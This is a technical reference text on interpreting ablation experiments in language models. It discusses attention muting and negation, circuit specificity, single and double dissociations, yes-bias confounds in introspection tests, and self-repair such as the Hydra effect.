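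Scrambled answers can't explain the gain, because they would push accuracy towards 50 per cent. Zhou and colleagues also argue that the intact models' scores near 50 per cent come from a bias rather than guessing. They tested OLMo-2 at many points during training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off, although the model responded to "not" from early on.

The comparison with the logit lens suggests that the late MLP blocks help. In Llama, the logit lens, which skips all the later computation, never raised accuracy above 53.6 per cent, while muting only the attention raised it to 67.8 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because the logit lens applies the model's final step to vectors that step was not trained to read.

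Zhou and colleagues got a more detailed picture of Llama by muting windows of layers. They kept the attention weights of the other layers at their normal values and scored several right and wrong answers per prompt. Accuracy fell sharply when they muted a window around layer 14, and rose above normal when they muted one around layer 17. Muting much later windows made little difference. This fits the other sweep, where the best result came from muting everything from layer 17 on, which spares layer 14 and removes the harmful attention around layer 17. The match may be off by one layer, because they number layers from 1 in some results and from 0 in others.

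### Testing the negation result

Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer using the same prompts on which they report its accuracy, so the reported accuracy is somewhat too high. The 648 negated prompts are rewordings of 162 questions. If only the questions count as independent, the standard error of each accuracy is about 4 percentage points, and the best of 32 independent attempts would beat their average by about two standard errors, or 8 points, through luck alone. The accuracy is probably inflated by less than this, because neighbouring starting layers mute almost the same attention and give similar scores.

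Llama's gain of 17.3 points and Mistral's of 20.7 are too large for this to explain. The gains of 7.8 points in Qwen2.5 and 8.5 in Qwen3 are less certain. The fact that all six models improved doesn't mean much either, because a maximum over starting layers will rarely fall below the intact score when one option is to mute only the last layer.

Accuracy on the positive prompts was the main check on side effects. It was already close to normal when muting began at the best layer for negation, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the harmful attention is largely separate from what the model needs for positive prompts. But accuracy can stay high even when the logits change a lot. Suppose D is −0.5 on the negated prompt and −4 on the positive one, where the model should prefer "frog". If late attention subtracts 1 from both, muting it gives 0.5 and −3. The negated answer becomes right and the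 positive answer stays right, although the muted layers had the same effect on both prompts.

Late attention may therefore favour the word that usually goes with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt contains "not". This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' description of it as a shortcut. These layers may not process negation at all, so we can't conclude that they process it badly.

The positive prompts are also short and need only one familiar word, so they can't show what else the muting would break. Late attention matters for reciting text in Menta and colleagues' models and for copying names in Qwen3-8B. Zhou and colleagues call their ablation a "plug-and-play remedy", but they would need to test it on longer answers and unrelated tasks before anyone could use it that way.

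The evidence that negation depends on the middle layers is stronger because two other methods gave the same result. The first is path patching, a form of activation patching that traces how chosen parts of the model affect the output. Zhou and colleagues copied the last-token attention outputs of several layers from a run on the positive prompt into a run on the negated prompt, and checked whether the answer changed. The middle layers mattered most in both Llama and Mistral, as they had under muting.

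Only attention-sink ablation revealed the harmful attention around layer 17 and showed that later layers are irrelevant. Path patching showed neither, which is expected if the harmful attention pushes towards "frog" on both prompts, since copying it from one prompt to the other would change little.

The other method decoded what the attention adds. For layers 10 to 18, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention output at the last token and listed the ten words it promoted most. Another language model then judged whether any of them fitted the negated idea, as "solid" fits "not gas". It found a match in at least one layer for more than 80 per cent of the prompts. With up to 90 words to choose from for each prompt, some matches will be accidental. The figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge would find a match in the output for an unrelated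 prompt.

The variation between layers is more informative, because accidental matches should be about equally common in all of them. In Llama, matches were most frequent at layer 14, where muting had done the most harm. For more than 30 per cent of prompts, words related to the negated idea were among the most suppressed, again most often at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model mainly builds a representation of "not gas" and, to a lesser extent, suppresses "gas" itself.

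Their account of the steps before and after layer 14 is less certain. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at the negated phrase whether the prompt contained "not". This shows that the information is present there, but not that the model uses it. To study the later steps, they looked in the MLP blocks of roughly layers 17 to 25 for learned features that promote the right answer. They inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features of this kind for eight.

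## When one ablation changes many behaviours at once

When Menta and colleagues muted a single early layer, their models lost recall and often general ability as well. Both abilities might rely on the same component in that layer, or muting it might have disrupted the whole model. Both scores would drop in either case, so a researcher who sees a broad effect needs further observations to tell which explanation is right.

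### Four explanations

Muting a layer may leave later layers with vectors they can't process, which makes the model worse at everything. The muted layer may contain a part that several behaviours share, such as a head that carries the subject of a question to the last token. It may perform an earlier step that the behaviours depend on, such as working out what the question asks or which format the answer should take. Or muting may shift the model's bias between answers, for example towards "yes", which changes the score on any test where one answer is right more often than the other.

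| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | Measure prediction of ordinary text, and repeat the experiment with matched controls and a gentler ablation | Prediction gets much worse, random ablations do as much harm, or the gentler ablation removes the effect |
| Shared part | Replace what the part carries with content from another prompt | Each affected behaviour changes to the answer that fits the new content |
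| Lost earlier step | Supply the step in the prompt, or compare the answer options directly | The behaviour returns with the layer still muted |
| Shifted answer bias | Ask each question in two forms, one where "yes" is right and one where "no" is right | One form gets worse and the other improves |

General damage is the first explanation to check after zeroing, which can change the scale of everything that later layers read.

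Muting a layer can also disrupt several behaviours by removing an earlier step they share, while the computation of interest still works. Suppose the muted model fails on a prompt that describes a shopping trip and asks for the total of two prices. If it still answers "3 + 4 =" correctly, it can still add, and it probably needed the muted layer to find the prices in the story.

When an ablation breaks a model's answer format, accuracy often falls below chance. On a test with four lettered options, random guessing scores 25 per cent, but a model that replies with a word instead of a letter scores 0. A strong bias towards one letter can also push accuracy below chance if that letter is rarely the right answer. Comparing only the probabilities of the four letters shows whether the model still ranks the right one highest.

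Both explanations can be true at once. An early layer may contain a head that many behaviours depend on, and zeroing the layer may also do general damage.

### Comparing the drops

Before running these tests, a researcher needs to know how broad the effect is, which means scoring several comparison behaviours under the same ablations as the target. The drops in this invented example are in percentage points of accuracy:

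| Muted layers | Drop in the target | Mean drop in the comparison behaviours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Middle | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Late | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Muting the early layers lowers the target behaviour's score the most, but it lowers the other behaviours' scores almost as much. Muting the middle layers lowers the target's score by 30 points and barely changes the others, so the middle layers are a better place to look for something specific to the target. The target may still need the early layers, and so may the other behaviours.

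The differences in the table assume that a point means the same for every behaviour, which is rarely true. A behaviour can usually fall only as far as guessing, so a fairer measure is the share of that distance it has lost:

scaled drop = (intact score − muted score) / (intact score − score from guessing)

Suppose the target is a free-answer task that the intact model gets right 80 per cent of the time and would almost never get right by guessing. The comparison behaviours are two-choice tasks with an intact score of 90 per cent and a guessing score of 50 per cent. Each task's range is the gap between its intact and guessing scores. Muting the early layers lowers the scores by similar amounts, but it removes 50 per cent of the target's range (40 of 80 points) and 95 per cent of the comparison range (38 of 40 points), so it harms the comparison tasks much more. Muting the middle layers removes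 38 per cent of the target's range and 10 per cent of the comparison range, so the target still stands out, though by less than the raw drops suggest.

Scaling becomes unreliable when the intact score is close to guessing. Gemma 2 2B Instruct, one of the models in a study by Li and Subramani, evaluated true-or-false expressions correctly 57 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A drop of 4 points would be more than half of its 7-point margin over guessing, but could easily be noise. Replacing such a task is better than counting its small drop as evidence that an ablation had little effect on it.

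A mean can also hide an informative exception. If muting the middle layers leaves four comparison behaviours unchanged but lowers the score on a fifth by 20 points, the mean drop is 4 points. If the fifth is the behaviour most like the target, the two may rely on a shared part of the model. The choice of comparisons also matters, because any layer will look specific to a hard target if all the comparisons are easy.

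### The specificity gap

The table compares different behaviours under the same ablation. Li and Subramani define a specificity gap that instead compares different ablations on the same behaviour. Let Δ(A, S) be the drop in task A when a researcher ablates the set of parts S, and let S_A be the parts found for task A. The gap is

gap(A) = Δ(A, S_A) − mean over other tasks B of Δ(A, S_B)

A gap near zero means that ablating the parts located for other tasks harms performance on task A about as much as ablating the parts located for A. Every score in the formula comes from task A, so the two terms have the same range and need no scaling against each other. Gaps for different tasks still need scaling before they are compared. However, the researcher must also locate the parts for every comparison task.

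The two measures can disagree. In the invented table, suppose a researcher assigns the middle layers to the target and the early layers to all the comparison behaviours. The target's specificity gap is then 30 − 40 = −10, although muting the middle layers hurts almost nothing else. If the researcher locates parts for every task and tests each set of parts on every task, the two measures' averages across tasks are equal, because both subtract the same mean cross-task drop from the same mean own-task drop.

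Li and Subramani calculated the gap for six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, completing the "Mary and John" sentences, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and answering two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with roughly two to four billion parameters.

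For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much each part of the model mattered by comparing its value on that prompt with its value on an altered prompt that has a different answer. They kept the top 10 per cent of parts for each prompt, and defined a task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of its prompts. This is a looser use of "circuit" than in this reference, because it doesn't include an account of what the parts do.

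They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. As a first check, they compared it with a matched control:

necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / intact accuracy

They ran each experiment with two kinds of part, either whole heads and MLP blocks or individual neurons inside MLP blocks, and with two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP. The table gives averages over models and tasks, except for overlap, which is a median. Overlap is the share of one prompt's parts that belong to the task's circuit.

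| Parts | Method | Necessity | Specificity gap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

In the first row, ablating another task's circuit harms a task about as much as ablating its own. Someone who studied only one task could miss this, because the task's circuit recurs from prompt to prompt and ablating it does far more damage than ablating random parts, so it would look like a genuine finding about that task.

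RelP's gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. With a necessity of only 0.11, these circuits did little more damage than random parts, so there was less of an effect that could be specific to one task. The two methods also select largely different parts. The number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either is 0.23 for the two methods' circuits for the same task, but 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

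Neuron circuits are much more specific, but ablating them still harms other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent of it on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's neurons still removed 26 to 31 per cent of the accuracy on these four tasks. The gap between the two effects shrank as the circuits grew. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30 per cent of neurons for each prompt, it fell to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and 14.8 with RelP.

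The "Mary and John" sentences are an exception at this level, because ablating their neuron circuit did not change accuracy. A related experiment on Gemma-2-2B, using learned features instead of neurons, suggests why. Ablating the features that recurred across prompts did no harm, but ablating each prompt's most important features cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

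Addition is an exception among circuits of heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits, this time keeping only parts that appeared for every prompt, and separated the parts common to both tasks from those found in only one. Ablating the common parts did the most damage to every task except addition. Ablating the parts found only in addition's circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the parts found only in its circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

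### How much of this applies to attention

Li and Subramani's results apply only partly to muting attention, which leaves the MLP blocks running. Under EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up 93.5 per cent of the circuits in Gemma 2 2B and 98.5 per cent in its instruction-tuned version. Overlap between such circuits is almost unavoidable, because a circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 24 parts and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Two circuits made up only of MLP blocks must share at least 22 of them. There are also too few MLP blocks outside each circuit to form a properly matched control.

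The gap was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, where heads made up between half and three quarters of each circuit. But even in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six circuits were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks are only 4 per cent of the parts. One of the other three was an attention head that attended mostly to the beginning-of-text marker. Another attended to whatever content the task required, giving 34 per cent of its attention to the digits in addition and 47 per cent to the names in the "Mary and John" sentences. This head is a plausible example of a shared part, though Li and Subramani did not ablate it separately.

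More direct evidence about attention comes from vision-language models. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a box around an object and to say where it was relative to another object in the same picture. They ran the models on each picture with the object visible and again with it erased. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much of each ability returned.

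In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the most effective heads for both tasks lay around layers 11 to 16. Three of the top ten were the same, far more than chance would give among the model's 1,600 heads, but the other seven differed. Muting those layers could therefore break both behaviours mainly because their separate heads happen to lie close together. Zeroing the heads that mattered for drawing boxes also sharply reduced accuracy on the relations, so the tasks aren't independent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two tasks start from the same information about the objects and then process it with largely different heads.

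### Whether reuse is a fault

A low specificity gap counts against a circuit only if tasks should have separate circuits. Li and Subramani answer their own criticism by suggesting that models may reuse general operations for many tasks, and that this may be how they generalise. For instance, a model can follow a new pattern in its prompt because it finds an earlier item and links it to another using operations that work on any content. If so, the parts that many circuits share deserve study in their own right.

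Earlier researchers had interpreted overlap between circuits as evidence that two tasks use the same procedure. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences shares 78 per cent of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani object that circuits also overlap between tasks as different as addition and science questions, so overlap alone can't show a common procedure. Both points seem right. Two tasks may share a part because it does the same specific job in both, or because nothing in the model works without it. Ablating the part produces the same drops in either case.

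Replacing the part's content can separate these possibilities. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens averages how a small change in the residual stream h at one position t affects the final layer at that position and all later ones:

J = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

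The average covers a thousand prompts. Combining it with the model's last step, which turns vectors into token scores, gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. Moving along the direction for "France" makes the model, on average, more likely to say "France" now or later.

The researchers swapped the direction for France with the direction for China in prompts that asked about different facts. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. General damage can't explain this, because the model's answers were correct for China. The three behaviours evidently draw on the same representation. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the evidence for a shared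 representation is stronger for countries than for numbers.

### An ablation that spared some abilities

The same researchers also removed this kind of content altogether. They found the ten most active of these directions at every token position, over a range of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and removed the residual stream's component along each. They kept any direction whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens in the intact model, because removing it could simply have blocked the answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

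They tested fourteen tasks and compared the scores with those of the intact model and of a smaller intact model, Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even in the heavy version | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar |
| Scores well below the smaller model's | Two-step reasoning, open trivia questions, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
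| Smaller when the model writes out its steps | School maths problems, answered directly or with written steps |

Heavy ablation cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but it usually changed next-token predictions on ordinary text much less. This difference is hard to explain by general damage. The maths result also fits the idea that an earlier step was lost, because a model that writes down an intermediate result doesn't need to hold it internally.

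Anthropic's researchers interpret the removed content as a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use. They think the model needs this workspace for flexible reasoning but not for automatic processing. They concede that it isn't always obvious in advance which tasks are automatic, and suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't depend on the workspace. Under that definition, it would be circular to cite the tasks that survived the ablation as evidence that automatic processing bypasses the workspace.

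The trivia result shows that the interpretation depends on how the tasks are labelled. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the workspace. Yet the ablation impaired performance on open trivia questions, but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions. It might therefore interfere with producing an answer more than with reasoning, because the researchers protected likely next tokens but not words that the model would need several tokens later. The maths result is evidence against this being the full explanation, since writing out the steps requires more text but made the model more robust.

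Another experiment avoids some of these difficulties by using the same information for every task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted it. The researchers found the same split across eight passages in various languages. Task difficulty can't explain why the answers changed to ones that fit French, even though harder tasks might fail more often under any ablation.

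Ablating the workspace in three Claude models seems to reduce experiential language whoever the subject is. The ablated models used far less of it when asked to narrate their stream of consciousness, whereas other perturbations of the same size left it near its normal level. The same drop occurred in a comparison task, where the models described a person waiting by the phone for bad news, so the first result may not mean that the models had lost access to their own states. The quality of their stories fell only slightly, which makes a general loss of writing ability unlikely.

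### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when damage impairs one ability much more than another. The workspace ablation and the muting of the middle layers in the invented table are both examples. A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate parts, because the impaired ability may just be more fragile.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Liu and colleagues replaced the part of the image showing an object with uninformative average values. The model's success at drawing a box around the object fell from 84.5 to 19.6 per cent, while its accuracy on the object's position relative to another object fell only from 96.1 to 94.8 per cent. The result supports their conclusion that the model doesn't need a precise location to judge the relation. But both tasks could still use the same information about position, if what remained was good enough to tell left from right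 but too rough to draw a box.

A double dissociation requires two lesions with opposite effects. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example of patients with damage to Broca's area, who have difficulty producing speech, and patients with damage to Wernicke's area, who have difficulty understanding it. This pattern can't be explained by one ability simply being more fragile than the other, so researchers have traditionally inferred that the two areas are at least partly independent.

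The contrast is even sharper in reading disorders. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes one patient who read all regular and invented words correctly but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Another read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers concluded that the brain has one system for spelling rules and another for whole words.

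Lesions of different severity can imitate this pattern. Here is an invented case in which the intact model scores 90 per cent on both behaviours:

| | Target | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers muted | 50% | 80% |
| Twelve layers muted | 40% | 10% |

Muting four layers hurts the target more than the comparison, and muting twelve hurts the comparison more than the target, but muting twelve does more damage to both. A single resource could explain these scores if the target declines early and then levels off, while the comparison holds up for longer and then collapses. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. To rule it out, each ablation has to hurt its own behaviour more than the other ablation does. With two behaviours, this is the same as requiring both specificity gaps to be positive.

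The first invented table does not show a double dissociation. Muting the middle layers lowers the target score by 30 points and the comparison scores by 4, so a double dissociation would need other layers whose muting lowers the comparison scores by more than 4 points and the target score by less than 30. Muting the early layers lowers the comparison scores by 38 points, but it also lowers the target score by 40.

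Even when ablations produce a double dissociation, the two behaviours may not depend on separate parts. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, studied a neural network that pronounces written words by way of their meaning. The network has no separate components for concrete words such as "table" and abstract words such as "truth". Yet some lesions mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, and others mainly impaired its reading of abstract ones.

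The location of the damage affected which words were impaired, but did not fully determine it. Lesions to the connections coming from the written word tended to impair abstract words, and lesions to the connections that refine the meaning tended to impair concrete words, but random lesions in either place could do the opposite. Because lesions of the same kind and size gave conflicting results, a researcher who saw only one of each could easily have reported that the two sets of connections handle different kinds of words. Plaut concludes that single cases are risky evidence, and that interpreting damage requires a theory of how the whole system works.

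Bullinaria thinks this result differs from his own more in terminology than in conclusion. In his simulations with distributed networks, where every item uses the same connections, damage produced only single dissociations once he excluded artefacts of small networks and differences in word frequency, with regular words surviving better than irregular ones. But general damage to such a network could produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular words and rare regular ones. Both accounts therefore allow opposite patterns of loss without a separate module for each kind of item.

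A double dissociation is good evidence that two behaviours depend on the model in different ways, and that neither ablation damages everything equally. It doesn't show that each behaviour has its own layers. Muting a whole layer also provides only one example of damage to that layer, so muting several random halves of its heads is a useful check on whether the pattern persists.

### A bias towards "yes"

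An ablation can also appear to create or destroy an ability by changing how readily the model gives a particular answer. Suppose the intact model is right on 80 of 100 questions where the answer is "yes" and 80 of 100 where it is "no". After muting, it is right on 98 of the first group and 30 of the second. Accuracy would fall by 50 points on a test with only "no" questions and rise by 18 on one with only "yes" questions. Yet the muted model may still distinguish the two kinds of question quite well, since it answers "yes" to 98 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second.

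The best-studied examples come from activation steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream instead of removing something. Researchers add a vector for a concept such as "oceans", tell the model that they may have injected a thought, and ask whether it detects one. Models sometimes say yes and name the concept. This looks like introspection, but the model might also say yes because the vector has disturbed its choice between "yes" and "no".

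An independent researcher tested this on 14 open models by asking unrelated questions under the same steering, such as whether the Earth is flat. The measure was the difference between the two answers' logits:

D = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

On average across the models, steering raised D by almost the same amount for the unrelated questions as for the question about injected thoughts. The difference between the two shifts was 0.01, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.14 to 0.16. Individual models ranged from about −2.8 to +4.1, so the average doesn't show that every model behaves this way.

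The researcher then reversed the questions, asking for example whether the Earth is round. Steering now tended to lower D. The intervention therefore seems to make models less certain, which looks like a bias towards "yes" only when the usual answer is "no". A bias adds a constant b to D, while a loss of certainty multiplies D by a number c between 0 and 1. If D is −4, both b = 3 and c = 0.25 change it to −1, so the two effects are indistinguishable. If D is +4, the same bias raises it to 7 and the same loss of certainty lowers it to 1. A muting experiment needs both kinds of question for the same reason. It also needs a finer measure than the written answers, since the written answer is still "no" at D = −1.

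The bias also depends on the model and the wording of the question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, steered two very large open models and found little general bias towards "yes" on plain factual questions, where steering made "yes" less likely relative to "no". But when they worded the control questions more like the original, a bias appeared at many layers. At some of these layers, the models answered "yes" as often when asked whether another model had received an injected thought as when asked whether they had received one themselves.

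The bias persisted even in layers where the models distinguished themselves from other models. At one setting, Qwen3-235B said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 per cent of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it made either of these claims, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence of real detection. Detection rates also stayed about the same when they stopped steering before the model began its answer, so the added vector was not simply making the model say "yes" as it wrote.

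Their plain factual questions would have missed most of this bias. The control questions in a muting experiment should therefore match the target's wording, length and answer format, and differ only in what the model has to know or work out.

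## When muting a layer changes little although the layer matters

Muting a layer sometimes has almost no effect on a behaviour, even though the layer contributes to it whenever the intact model runs. This can happen for four reasons:

- Another layer carries the same information, so the model loses nothing.
- A later part of the model changes its output and makes up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.
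- The layer contains one head that serves the behaviour and another that works against it, and muting removes both.
- The measure is too coarse to register the change, as accuracy can be.

The third reason is that heads in the same layer can cancel each other out. If one head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer and another subtracts 3, muting the layer leaves the logit unchanged, while ablating either head alone moves it by 3. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect across all of GPT-2 small by replacing heads' outputs with outputs from prompts about other people. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 4.7 logits, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads must therefore have favoured the wrong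 name on balance, at least once the circuit's outputs had been replaced.

### The Hydra effect

Researchers first described self-repair in 2022, in the original study of that circuit. When they ablated the name movers, which are the heads that copy the right name to the end of the prompt, other heads began to copy it instead.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in whole layers. They gave a model of seven billion parameters from the Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer they compared two measures of importance:

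- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They calculated it by applying the model's final step to that output alone.
- The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablated the layer by resampling and let all later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect. It should have done at least as much, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. Outside the late layers, the damage from ablation correlated poorly with the direct effect.

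To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Many late MLP blocks also changed. In the intact model these blocks lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the attention layer that promoted that answer was ablated.

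In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that adds 2 to the right answer's logit would seem to add only 0.6. Later attention layers contributed more to the compensation when an early layer was ablated, but when layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all of it came from MLP blocks. Muting a second attention layer would not expose this kind of compensation, because the MLP blocks would still be running.

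One early explanation for self-repair was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and so might train other parts to compensate. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

### Repair without a repairer

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether the effect depended on factual prompts or on ablating whole layers. They ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary training text, up to a million tokens per model, and calculated

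self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers. Its size varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so ablation improved the prediction. A researcher therefore can't work out a head's original effect from a small drop by assuming a fixed rate of repair.

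Self-repair appeared even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP block follows the ablated head. The remaining candidate was the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. If ablation shortens the vector, the factor falls to S′ and everything left in the vector grows:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

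Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the ablated head added 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 per cent rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, although no other part of the model took over the head's function.

As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. Zeroing is especially likely to cause this. They examined one head on the tokens where it mattered most, and found that zeroing it shortened the vector on every token, while resampling did so on 91 per cent. They suggest avoiding zeroing, or holding the normalisation factor at its value in the intact model during the ablation.

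Another mechanism explains the MLP response. If a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, where the layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10 per cent of that head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. In the smaller model tested for this, the most important neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

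Rushing and Nanda also speculate that each layer improves on a running guess at the answer. If an early head fails to do a job, a later head that can do it does it instead. This would explain the backup name movers, which do copy names on some ordinary text. But they noticed no self-repair for induction heads, so the idea can't explain every case.

### Backups that were already active

The word "repair" suggests that some part of the model reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were doing the same thing all along. They asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of removing these neurons, they moved their values in steps from the normal value (λ = 1), through the midpoint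 (λ = 0), to the value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later part supported the right verdict:

E(λ) = b + γλ

Here b and γ are constants for each part. Ahmad and colleagues call a part a counterweight if its γ is negative, which means it supports the verdict more as the main signal weakens. A backup that switches on only after a loss would produce a flat line followed by a rise. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at intermediate values well.

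On this account, self-repair looks noisy partly because zeroing, averaging and resampling each move the signal by a different amount on every prompt. Most of the evidence comes from the true-or-false task, where Ahmad and colleagues tested only parts whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth. In the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small, which they also tested, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the same kind of line, and all seven were counterweights. On the true-or-false task, rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two results are compatible, because changing a neuron to another natural value does not necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does.

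*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such backups can hide. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three main name movers lowered the preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the preference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was supporting the answer. The backups had also been contributing before the ablation, as Ahmad and colleagues' account would predict.

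The mix of mechanisms probably depends on the model and on how much of it is ablated. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair came from stronger contributions by later parts of the model.

### Overdetermination

If two people throw stones at a window and either stone is enough to break it, the window would still break if only one of them threw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that it undermines most causal methods in interpretability, because they rely on David Lewis's 1973 definition, in which an event depends on a cause if it would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. Muting a layer tests whether the behaviour would occur without that layer. When either of two layers is enough for the behaviour, muting them one at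 a time leaves the behaviour in place, and the experiment finds no cause.

Mueller adds that if A affects B and B affects C, C need not depend on A. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked, but they would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, muting an early layer can change what a later layer does, and the behaviour may need that later layer, yet the behaviour may not weaken.

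### The interaction of two layers

Muting two layers together can reveal what muting each alone misses. Let D be the drop in the score. The interaction of layers A and B is

I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

The table gives three invented cases, in percentage points of accuracy:

| | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | I(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant layers | 2 | 2 | 60 | 56 |
| Layers in series | 60 | 60 | 60 | −60 |
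| Opposing layers | 20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |

When two layers are redundant, each can make up for the loss of the other, so muting both causes a far larger drop than the sum of the drops from muting each alone. Layers in series each do one step of the same job. For example, layer A might carry a name to the middle of the prompt and layer B might carry it on to the end. Muting either one breaks the chain, and muting the other as well does no further harm. Opposing layers cancel each other's effects. Their interaction is zero, meaning that the joint drop equals the sum of the separate drops, so they have to be found by muting each one separately.

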